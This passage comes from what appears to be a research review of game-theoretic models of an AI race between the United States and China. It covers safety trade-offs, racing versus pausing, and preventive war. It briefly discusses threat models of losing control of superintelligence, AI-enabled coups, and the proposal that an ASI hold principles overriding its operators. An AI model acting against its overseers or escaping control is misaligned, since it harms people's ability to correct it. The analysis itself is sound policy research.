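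These cases fit the model only loosely. The model is about the safety of a new technology, whereas the danger in the missile race came from the number of weapons it produced. The examples were also chosen to illustrate the model's results. The first atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain returns. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. The United States went ahead with the first test while some of its scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although calculations had made this look very unlikely.

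The loser's precautions may matter too, since a losing state's AI can also cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the overall safety level as a weighted average of both states' choices. In the no-information case with µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and an infinitely decisive race, giving the two states equal weight raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Each state then controls only half of the safety level that applies if it wins, so it puts less effort into safety. When states know their capabilities, the loser is usually the weaker state and has cut more corners, which adds to the risk.

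Information can also help states restrain each other over time, which a single-round model can't capture. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Their result supports transparency about progress, at least among racers who have already slowed down.

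Sharing methods is different from sharing news of progress. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the pace a common rule would set if they publish every finding immediately, because none can get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

### The dangerous laggard

In both models so far, states choose their safety level once and learn nothing during the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, lets knowledge grow. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one a step below it. At level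 3 the technology is perfectly safe and effective, so a state benefits from waiting if its rival does not deploy first. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both states.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why some laggards gamble and others give up. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Losing does it a harm of e, its enmity, and a disaster does it a harm of 1. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing without one. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.5e, so it gambles if its enmity is above 0.2. A laggard much further behind, with a 1% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of disaster, faces an expected harm of 0.1 + 0.89e, so it gambles only if its enmity is above about 0.91. In the full model a laggard might also catch up, which gives it another reason to wait.

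The most dangerous laggard is therefore a capable one with high enmity. If it catches up, the risk can fall, because it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 11% for a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge and 1% for one that deploys a step below. When enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

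This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which public information is most dangerous when the two best teams are close. That model settles the race in one round, so neither of two equal rivals gains by waiting, whereas if knowledge grows over time, each can hope to win later with a safer version. Whether a narrower gap makes a race safer therefore depends partly on whether governments believe they still have time to learn, and a government that expects its rival to succeed within months may not believe this.

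Roussel and colleagues find another way the laggard can be more reckless than the leader. Under some conditions in their model, the leader pauses because it is likely to win and fears a disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

There is weak experimental evidence that racers who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but could cause a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. But the researchers found this effect in a later exploratory analysis, and both of their preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, failed.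 The effect was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous choice predicted participants' choices more reliably. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment could not test how people behave when a disaster harms everyone.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. With an enmity of 0.3 and a large gap between the states, the laggard waits if deploying its most powerful version carries slightly more than a 17% chance of disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to slightly below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises, though further improvements reduce it. Safety research is more likely to help bitter enemies, who would already be using their riskiest versions.

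One implication is that other countries could reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and think it may be better to reduce enmity. The most consistent result across all three models is that higher enmity either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. *The IAEA Solution* examines whether a leader could share some of its knowledge in return for restraint.

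### Assumptions about safety and disaster

All of these results depend on safety slowing racers down. In the first two models, each unit of safety lowers a racer's score by one unit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, argue that the trade-off arises because firms have limited resources, and whatever they spend on speed is unavailable for safety. If some precautions also made AI more reliable and useful, racers would take them anyway, and the models would overstate the danger.

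Caution may also slow racers less than they fear. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory that halves the share of computing power it gives to capability research takes 22 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. But a four-month delay could still lose the leader the race if it is only a few months ahead.

The models also assume that a disaster strikes everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every racer the same payoff of 0 when a disaster happens. This makes a racer care about its rival's precautions as well as its own. Stafford and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their main results still hold, but the leader no longer has a reason to hurry to prevent the laggard from causing a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind a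 disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing such an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Gan tries to estimate how much of the added risk in a race comes from the prize and how much from the carelessness of racers who bear only part of a shared danger. The added risk is the probability of catastrophe in a race minus the probability under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the added risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if it carries a 25% chance. The prize accounts for less when the carelessness is removed first, and averaging the two orders puts its share at 65% and 44%, respectively. These figures follow from an assumed speed and do not measure real laboratories, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make racing laboratories put half their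 computing power into research.

The racers in these models also know exactly how much danger each choice creates, which no government knows for transformative AI. A government that underestimates the danger will cut more corners than the equations predict, even if its enmity is low. The first two models put both states in the race from the start, so a state can decide how carefully to race but cannot stay out.

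## When states would rather race than stop

A government that can stay out of a race has to consider what its rival would do. If both stop, they avoid the danger, but a government that stops alone gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Katzke and Futerman argue that well-informed governments would prefer to stop together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that governments will race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Roussel and colleagues find that governments may stop or race, depending on how close the rivals are and whether they consider defeat worse than disaster.

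### Racing on the racers' own assumptions

Like people who favour racing, Katzke and Futerman assume that artificial superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue from these assumptions that a state could lose what it was trying to protect even if it won the race.

Racing could provoke a preventive war, which a rival might hope to keep limited by using cyber or conventional weapons. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then the leader would have little reason to hurry. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either. It can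 stop a rival from keeping pace by stealing research, but that gives the rival more reason to attack.

Even without a war, the leader might lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI could be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, since slow growth would give rivals time to copy the technology or intervene. Fast growth would plausibly also make losing control more likely, because it would leave little time to replace control methods that stop working on more capable systems. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing reply that research on making AI do what people intend needs the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, fast progress would also speed up safety work.

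The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled ASI would be as dominant at home as abroad, so a coup would be much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think an ASI would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out such principles takes time and public debate, but a race would encourage speed and secrecy. They suspect no effective limits may exist. In that case, an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend, and the best available outcome would be "enlightened despotism".

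This argument is strong against the usual American case for racing, which rests on protecting democracy, but it is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor, but the people who decide whether to race may expect to be in control afterwards, and some of them might welcome the extra power. An authoritarian ruler also has no democratic checks to lose, although one might fear that a general or a company would seize the system. The prediction also depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states seek security rather than dominance, because a government that wants to dominate gains more from being the only one to race.

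### How large the danger must be

A government might accept a small risk of these outcomes for a large prize, so Katzke and Futerman are too quick to conclude that any non-negligible chance of them would make both states prefer mutual restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, works out how large the risk must be before both states prefer restraint.

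Suppose a state values winning at 1, a disaster at −D and a world where nobody builds ASI at 0. If it builds alone and the probability of disaster is q, its expected payoff is (1 − q) − qD. This is negative when q exceeds 1/(1 + D), and mutual restraint is then an equilibrium. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the risk has to exceed 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

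The harm of losing does not appear in this formula, because a state cannot lose to a rival that never builds, but it does affect how much a state must trust its rival. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, a disaster costs 9, and losing to a rival's successful ASI costs 1. A state expects −1 if it builds alone, −1.8 if both race and −2.6 if only its rival builds. It should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too, but that threshold rises to 71% if losing costs 5. So the fear of subordination can wreck an agreement that both sides would prefer, even though the game remains a trust dilemma.

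Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can therefore be far from perfect and still be enough. With the payoffs in their table, a state needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. But those numbers were meant to rank the outcomes, and the required confidence depends on the size of the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be 50% confident.

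*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two states will develop AGI even if neither accelerates, and that each chooses only between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A state at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a state's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma.

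Suppose the winner receives A = 100, the loser receives B = 20, and a state that holds back alone wins with probability x = 0.3, compared with 0.5 if both hold back. Accelerating alone then gains a state 0.2 × 80, or 16, so restraint can last only if the shared cost of racing is above 16. If the loser received nothing, that cost would have to exceed 20, and if the loser received 80, it would only have to exceed 4. The harm of losing therefore helps determine which game the states are in, because a state that holds back might still lose.

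Abraham and colleagues also model the contest over many rounds, with ordinary AI products bringing in returns until AGI arrives. In their example, with a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, states can sustain restraint as long as developing carefully earns 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 6. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments expect AGI soon. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that the basic equilibrium is mutual sabotage and that repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control.

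### A danger that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* begins at a later stage, when two states are close to deploying AGI and each expects the other to go ahead. AGI is worth V if it works as intended, which happens with probability π. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. The state that deploys first has paid I to develop the technology, and the other state receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

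- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. Going first gives 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and going second gives −200. Each state prefers to go first by 70, though both expect a heavy loss. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70.

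The paper calls the range of prizes that produces this result the "suicide region". In the example, a state prefers going first to going second if the prize is above 12.5, but expects to gain from going first only if the prize is above 262.5. Raising D to 10,000 raises the upper limit to about 2,500. A worse disaster therefore makes the region larger without changing the incentive to go first.

In nuclear deterrence, a state that decides not to launch a first strike usually avoids the war, so the harm of war counts only against striking. In the AGI model, however, a state that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails. In its shorter version of the argument, the Lowy Institute concludes that the risk of extinction becomes a fixed condition of the game.

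Sharing the prize would restore caution. The paper's threshold is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this is 200/410, or about 49%. At that share, going first and going second become equally attractive at the same prize value where both break even, so neither state deploys at an expected loss. As D grows, S* approaches one half. A smaller share can be enough for a particular prize. When V is 100, the states stop wanting to go first once the loser's share exceeds about 44%, while a share of 25% only cuts the advantage of going first from 70 to 30. The winner would therefore have to give up nearly half the prize after it no longer needed the loser's cooperation.

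The paper also considers requiring a deposit that whoever deploys an uncertified system would forfeit. The deposit would have to equal 2D to make a state behave as if it cared about both countries' losses. According to the paper, nobody could post that much when D is the loss from a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still discourage deployment. A government could require deposits from its own companies, but there is no authority above the United States and China to collect from them.

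The cancellation is exact only if both states believe their systems are equally safe. In the example, suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going second is then worth −300 to that state, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. If both governments think this way, each will see racing as a duty. A government that thought its rival's system was 10 percentage points safer than its own would instead prefer to let the rival go first, by a margin of 30.

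For similar reasons, the paper doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. The disaster might convince governments that D is larger, but D does not affect who wants to go first. A larger D also makes going first more urgent for a government that trusts only its own precautions. A limited disaster would help if it led states to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize.

### Racing and pausing with unequal rivals

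In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, with full precautions and no risk. Precautions slow a state down, as in the 2013 model of racing teams. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C, where W is the winner's advantage. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and a measure of uncertainty, σ (sigma). When σ is 0.1 and both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 73% chance of winning.

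Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's score. A laggard that starts 0.1 behind therefore ends up 0.05 ahead, and its chance of winning rises from 27% to 62%. The appendix gives four thresholds for the cost of disaster, C, above which a state prefers to pause. In the formulas, P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster (85%), and B is (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here. The last two columns give the thresholds for a lead of 0.1.

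| Choice | Pauses if C is at least | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | W(1 − P)(1 − e^−B)/(1 − s) − 1 | 0.39 | any positive C |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | WP(1 − e^−B)/(1 − s) − 1 | 2.79 | 1.65 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 4.31 | 2.71 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | sWP(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 13.42 | 9.10 |

With a disaster cost of 2 in a winner-take-all race (W = 1), the laggard expects a payoff of 0.27 if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, it expects 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.34, so it prefers to race. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it prefers to race if the laggard races, so the only equilibrium is for both to race.

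If W is 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3. The laggard now expects 0.49 if both pause and 0.46 if it races alone, so it is willing to pause if the leader does. Each state still prefers to race if the other races. The game has become a trust dilemma because losing is less bad, so the laggard gains less from winning recklessly.

Changing the numbers further produces the remaining two cases. If the winner takes all but a disaster costs 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too. If the disaster cost stays at 2 and the lead widens to 0.2, the leader again pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

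W and C matter only through the ratio W/(1 + C), the harm of losing divided by the harm of disaster, which is the enmity of the earlier models. With a lead of 0.1, both states race if enmity is above 0.26, face a trust dilemma if it is between 0.19 and 0.26, and pause if it is below 0.19. At this lead, the laggard will therefore join a pause only if it considers a disaster almost four times as bad as losing. The two worked examples have enmities of 0.33 and 0.23.

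More uncertainty favors a pause, as a less decisive race did in the earlier models. If σ doubles to 0.2 in the winner-take-all example, both states pause. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. In their equations, however, one state always wins, and σ only determines how much luck affects the outcome.

That feature also affects what the model implies about a moratorium. Even if both states "pause", one of them will still build ASI, though safely, and the leader is more likely to win. The result therefore supports a slow and careful race more directly than a permanent ban. A laggard that joins the pause accepts a 73% chance of losing, so it will join only if it finds losing tolerable.

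### Where the models disagree

The main disagreement is about whether a state's restraint lowers the risk it faces. Restraint does not lower the risk in the suicide region, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Katzke and Futerman think a state's restraint can lead its rival to show restraint too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even a state that pauses alone lowers the risk somewhat, because it might still win with a safe system.

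The suicide-region example assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might wait instead, going first gives the state −130, and waiting gives −200 multiplied by the probability that the rival deploys, because both states get 0 if neither does. The state should therefore go first only if that probability is above 65%. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 96.5%. The size of the disaster cancels out only when the rival is certain to deploy. Otherwise, a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive.

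The harm of losing strengthens the case for racing. If subordination to the rival's successful AGI is also a loss of 100, the state in the first example should go first when the probability is above 46%. A government that fears subordination more than disaster will therefore race on weaker evidence about its rival. Rendall and colleagues expect such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

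Timing also explains part of the difference. *Strategic Preemption* studies a race already under way and distinguishes this from the choice that Abraham and colleagues model, which comes before the race begins. Both could be right at different times. An early agreement might hold because each side can see that the other is years from success, but a government that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is, partly because a state's own conduct influences whether its opponent races.

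Restraint is also worthwhile only if waiting improves safety. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the chance of success grows with research time according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.8 a year, two years of research give the 80% chance used in the example. If both states waited another two years, the chance would be 96%, and going first would bring an expected gain of 45 instead of a loss of 130. If λ were close to zero, more waiting would barely improve the chance of success. People who argue that safety research depends on building more capable models are in effect claiming that λ is low during a pause.

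### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such surveys cover the total danger from AI, but the models depend on the difference between the danger in a race and the danger under restraint, so researchers should ask the same experts to estimate both. Developers could add direct evidence by testing how much each extra month of safety work reduces the rate of dangerous behaviour in a new model.

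The loser's share depends on how quickly other states can reproduce a leading model and on whether their nuclear forces would survive, since a state that can still deter an attack keeps much of what it had. How long rivals took to match past breakthroughs would help in estimating the speed of reproduction, though it might be a poor guide if AI began to automate its own development.

How states rank subordination against disaster is harder to observe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite expert statements, polls and government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not how much subordination a government would accept to avoid a disaster. Rendall and colleagues offer contrary evidence, noting that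 the Trump administration has used the fear of losing ground to argue against regulation. Researchers could ask serving and former officials in both countries to choose between specific risks of subordination and of disaster. The answers would give only a rough range, because officials may act differently in a crisis than they say they would in a survey.

It would also help to know whether decision-makers respond to risk as all these models assume. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants' choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk. If officials behave similarly, better estimates of the danger would change their decisions less than the models imply, and evidence that the rival had slowed down would matter more.

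## Why a weaker state may fight rather than accept subordination

In most of the race models, a state that is behind can choose only how fast or how carefully to develop AI. But such a state could also attack the leader's project while it still has a chance of stopping the project. A war would hurt both sides, so the leader should be able to offer the laggard something better than fighting. Bargaining theory in political science, which studies war as a failed negotiation, explains why the laggard might refuse.

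### Why a deal normally beats war

War is expensive, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and save the cost. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

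Suppose a state would win a war with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and its rival c₂, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both sides then prefer peace if the first state gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Such a share exists as long as war costs anything.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war depends on their military strength. If a laggard has a 30% chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting, the laggard will accept as little as 20% of the stakes and the leader will give up as much as 40%. An unequal deal within that range doesn't by itself lead to war, because the laggard would expect to do worse by fighting. Fearon considers three reasons why states might still fail to agree: they hide how strong they are, they cannot divide what they are fighting over, or they cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

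### Hidden strength and indivisible stakes

Suppose the stakes are worth 100 and war costs each side 10. The leader does not know whether the laggard is strong, with a 30% chance of winning, or weak, with a 10% chance. War would be worth 20 to a strong laggard and nothing to a weak one. If the leader offers 20, either type accepts and the leader keeps 80. If it offers nothing, a weak laggard gives in, leaving the leader with 100, and a strong one fights, leaving the leader with 60. A leader that is 80% sure the laggard is weak expects 92 from offering nothing, so it does that and accepts a 20% risk of war.

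A strong lagging state cannot convince the leader that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak one would say the same. It may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. To prove that it had secretly broken into the leader's data centres, for example, a state would have to show how, and the leader would then lock it out. Japan had a similar problem before it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not explain its war plan to the Russians without spoiling it.

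Hidden strength may be a bigger problem with AI than with older weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which tests measure imprecisely. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms run inside it. A state might also not know that a rival's cyberattack has weakened it, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

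More information would not prevent every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that the usual models of hidden information imply that a state certain of what its opponent wanted would always rather appease it than fight. But in 1939, British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted. A government that learned more about a rival's AI project could likewise conclude that it had to act.

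Some stakes seem impossible to share. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and two states cannot both dominate the world. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war, since states can usually pay each other or link the dispute to other issues. Powell treats indivisible stakes as a problem of trust, which leaves two basic explanations for war between rational states. If war would give a state a 30% chance of the whole prize, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage. They do not draw lots because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize.

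### When power shifts too fast

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would like fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. This could lead a lagging state to attack rather than rely on the leader's promises.

Suppose two states dispute control of a prize worth 1 per period for ten periods. The laggard would win a war today with probability 0.3. From the next period on, the leader will be dominant and the laggard will have no leverage. If the laggard fights now, it has a 30% chance of controlling the prize for all ten periods, which gives an expected value of 3, minus its losses from the war. If it keeps the peace, the most the leader can give it now is the full value of the current period, which is 1. The leader can also promise a share of the later periods, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is dominant.

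| Case | Value of war to the laggard | Value of peace to the laggard | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs it 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Fights |
| War costs it 5 | −2 | 1 | Submits |
| War costs it 1.5, and the leader credibly promises 6% of each later period | 1.5 | 1.54 | Accepts the deal |
| War costs it 1.5, and it gives dominance a 50% chance | 1.5 | 1.6 | Waits |

The laggard fights whenever war costs it less than 2. War is bad for the leader too. If it also costs the leader 1.5, the leader expects 5.5 from fighting (70% of 10, minus 1.5) but 8.46 from a peace in which it gives up the first period and 6% of each later one. The leader would do better than in a war even if it gave up 38% of each later period, so war happens only because the laggard cannot rely on the leader's promise to share those periods.

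In Fearon's account, the laggard fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". It need not expect a later attack or think that the leader is malicious. Both states understand each other's motives perfectly, but the laggard mistrusts the leader because the leader will have the opportunity to demand more in the future.

The laggard would also keep the peace if it expected to retain some leverage. If its nuclear weapons could still force the leader to leave it 6% of each later period, peace would be worth 1.54 to it even without a promise from the leader. This is one reason it matters whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

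Powell gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down even if both sides know everything:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the laggard could each secure by force, t is the current period, and B is the total value of what they have to divide. δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much the leader's power grows in one period, and the right side is the surplus the two states would save by not fighting. If the leader's power grows by more than that surplus, no deal between them will hold.

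In the example, suppose war costs each side 1.5 and both states value all periods equally. The leader could secure 5.5 by fighting now and 9 from the next period on, when it will control everything that is left, so its power grows by 3.5. The surplus from peace is 10 − 5.5 − 1.5, or 3. This is less than 3.5, so the condition for war is met.

The condition becomes simpler if the stakes last indefinitely and both states are patient. If war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, the laggard fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the laggard fights to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points. A laggard whose chance of winning is about to fall from 30% to zero would fight only if war destroyed less than about 23% of the stakes. By this reasoning, no laggard should start a full nuclear war to escape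 subordination unless it values its independence far more than what the war would destroy.

### How the speed of the shift matters

A laggard could lose just as much power gradually without ever having a reason to attack. Suppose its chance of winning falls by 3 percentage points per period instead of vanishing at once, and war still costs it 1.5. War would be worth 1.5 to the laggard in the first period, 0.93 in the second (27% of nine periods, minus 1.5), 0.42 in the third and a negative amount from the fourth on. The leader can keep the peace by giving the laggard 57% of the benefits in the first period, 51% in the second, 42% in the third and nothing after that.

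The laggard ends up just as subordinate as in the original example. But along the way it always has enough leverage to collect the next payment, so the leader never has to promise more than the laggard can enforce. Powell describes a similar result, also from Fearon, about disputes over territory that is itself a source of power. States can trade away such territory peacefully as long as each concession shifts the balance only a little, but a concession that shifts it a lot, such as giving up a vital mountain pass, can lead to war.

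A gradual improvement in the leader's AI should therefore be less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden leap. Slower progress would give lagging states more time to catch up, but they could also become subordinate through a series of steps, each too small to fight over.

### A laggard that is unsure

No government could be certain that its rival was about to become dominant. In the last row of the table, the laggard gives this a 50% chance. If the leader does not become dominant, the laggard keeps its 30% chance of winning a war, and the leader must keep offering it at least what that war would be worth. With nine periods left, that is 2.7 minus the cost of 1.5, or 1.2. Peace is therefore worth 1 now plus half of 1.2, or 1.6. The laggard waits because this is slightly more than the 1.5 it expects from war.

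In this example, the laggard attacks only if it is more than 58% sure that dominance is coming. The threshold rises to 81% if it expects to keep a full 30% of each later period without dominance. But if fighting reduces its payoff by only 1, war is worth 2 and peace 1.85 to a laggard that is only 50% sure, so it attacks. Doubt about whether AI will bring dominance therefore prevents war more reliably when the laggard would lose more by fighting. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) gives a more general version of the breakdown condition that covers shifts in power that may not happen.

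These calculations assume the laggard must decide before it learns whether its rival will become dominant. If it expected a clear warning while it could still attack, it would do better to wait. Secrecy can therefore push a laggard to attack early, because the laggard cannot count on seeing the danger in time.

### Two other pressures to attack

A state may also attack because striking first gives it better odds than being struck first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace is hard to keep because neither can credibly promise not to shoot. In Powell's version of the argument, if war destroys a fifth of the stakes, no agreement is safe once striking first rather than second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. This could matter for sabotage,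 which works best when the target does not expect it. Fearon doubts that such an advantage is often enough to cause a war on its own, but it leaves less room for a deal when other obstacles to bargaining arise.

A laggard that could defend itself indefinitely might still choose war because defense is too expensive. Suppose it keeps 30% of the benefits in each period, worth 0.3, but has to spend 0.2 per period protecting its forces from the leader's AI. Ten periods of peace are then worth 1, while war is still worth 1.5 after subtracting its cost of 1.5. Powell cites President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

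### Would a state attack over AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, to stop a rival from racing to ASI. Writing for IAPS, Oscar Delaney summarizes their argument and connects the danger to Fearon's theory. Treaties normally hold partly because other countries can punish a violator by cutting trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. Delaney adds that rivals do not object to ASI itself, and that they would much prefer accepting it to risking nuclear war if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone.

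RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place them at the low end of a range of opinion, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

The RAND researchers agree with Powell about what would make an attack more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. The study's framework has four variables, and each has a counterpart in the worked example:

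- The expected shift in power is the laggard's loss of all leverage after one period.
- The effectiveness of an attack is its 30% chance of winning.
- The cost of an attack is 1.5 or 5.
- The perceived inevitability of conflict is how far the laggard expects the leader to exploit its dominance, which a credible 6% promise would limit.

The weakest part of the case for war may be the assumption that an attack would work. If the laggard's chance of winning were 10% instead of 30%, war would be worth 1 before any costs, no more than it could get from peace, so it would never attack. Rendall and colleagues think eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence, but think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI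 were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

An article in AI Frontiers argues that governments have the foresight to act, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. Chinese analysts are also probably as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is good evidence that states will prepare sabotage, but weaker evidence that a president or general secretary would order an attack that might lead to nuclear war, because the agencies that prepare such attacks don't decide whether to launch them.

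Governments that took powerful AI more seriously might be more likely to attack, which Clark says creates a dilemma for their advisers. Explaining how much AI could change the world may help governments prepare, but it may also persuade them that they must not let a rival develop powerful AI first.

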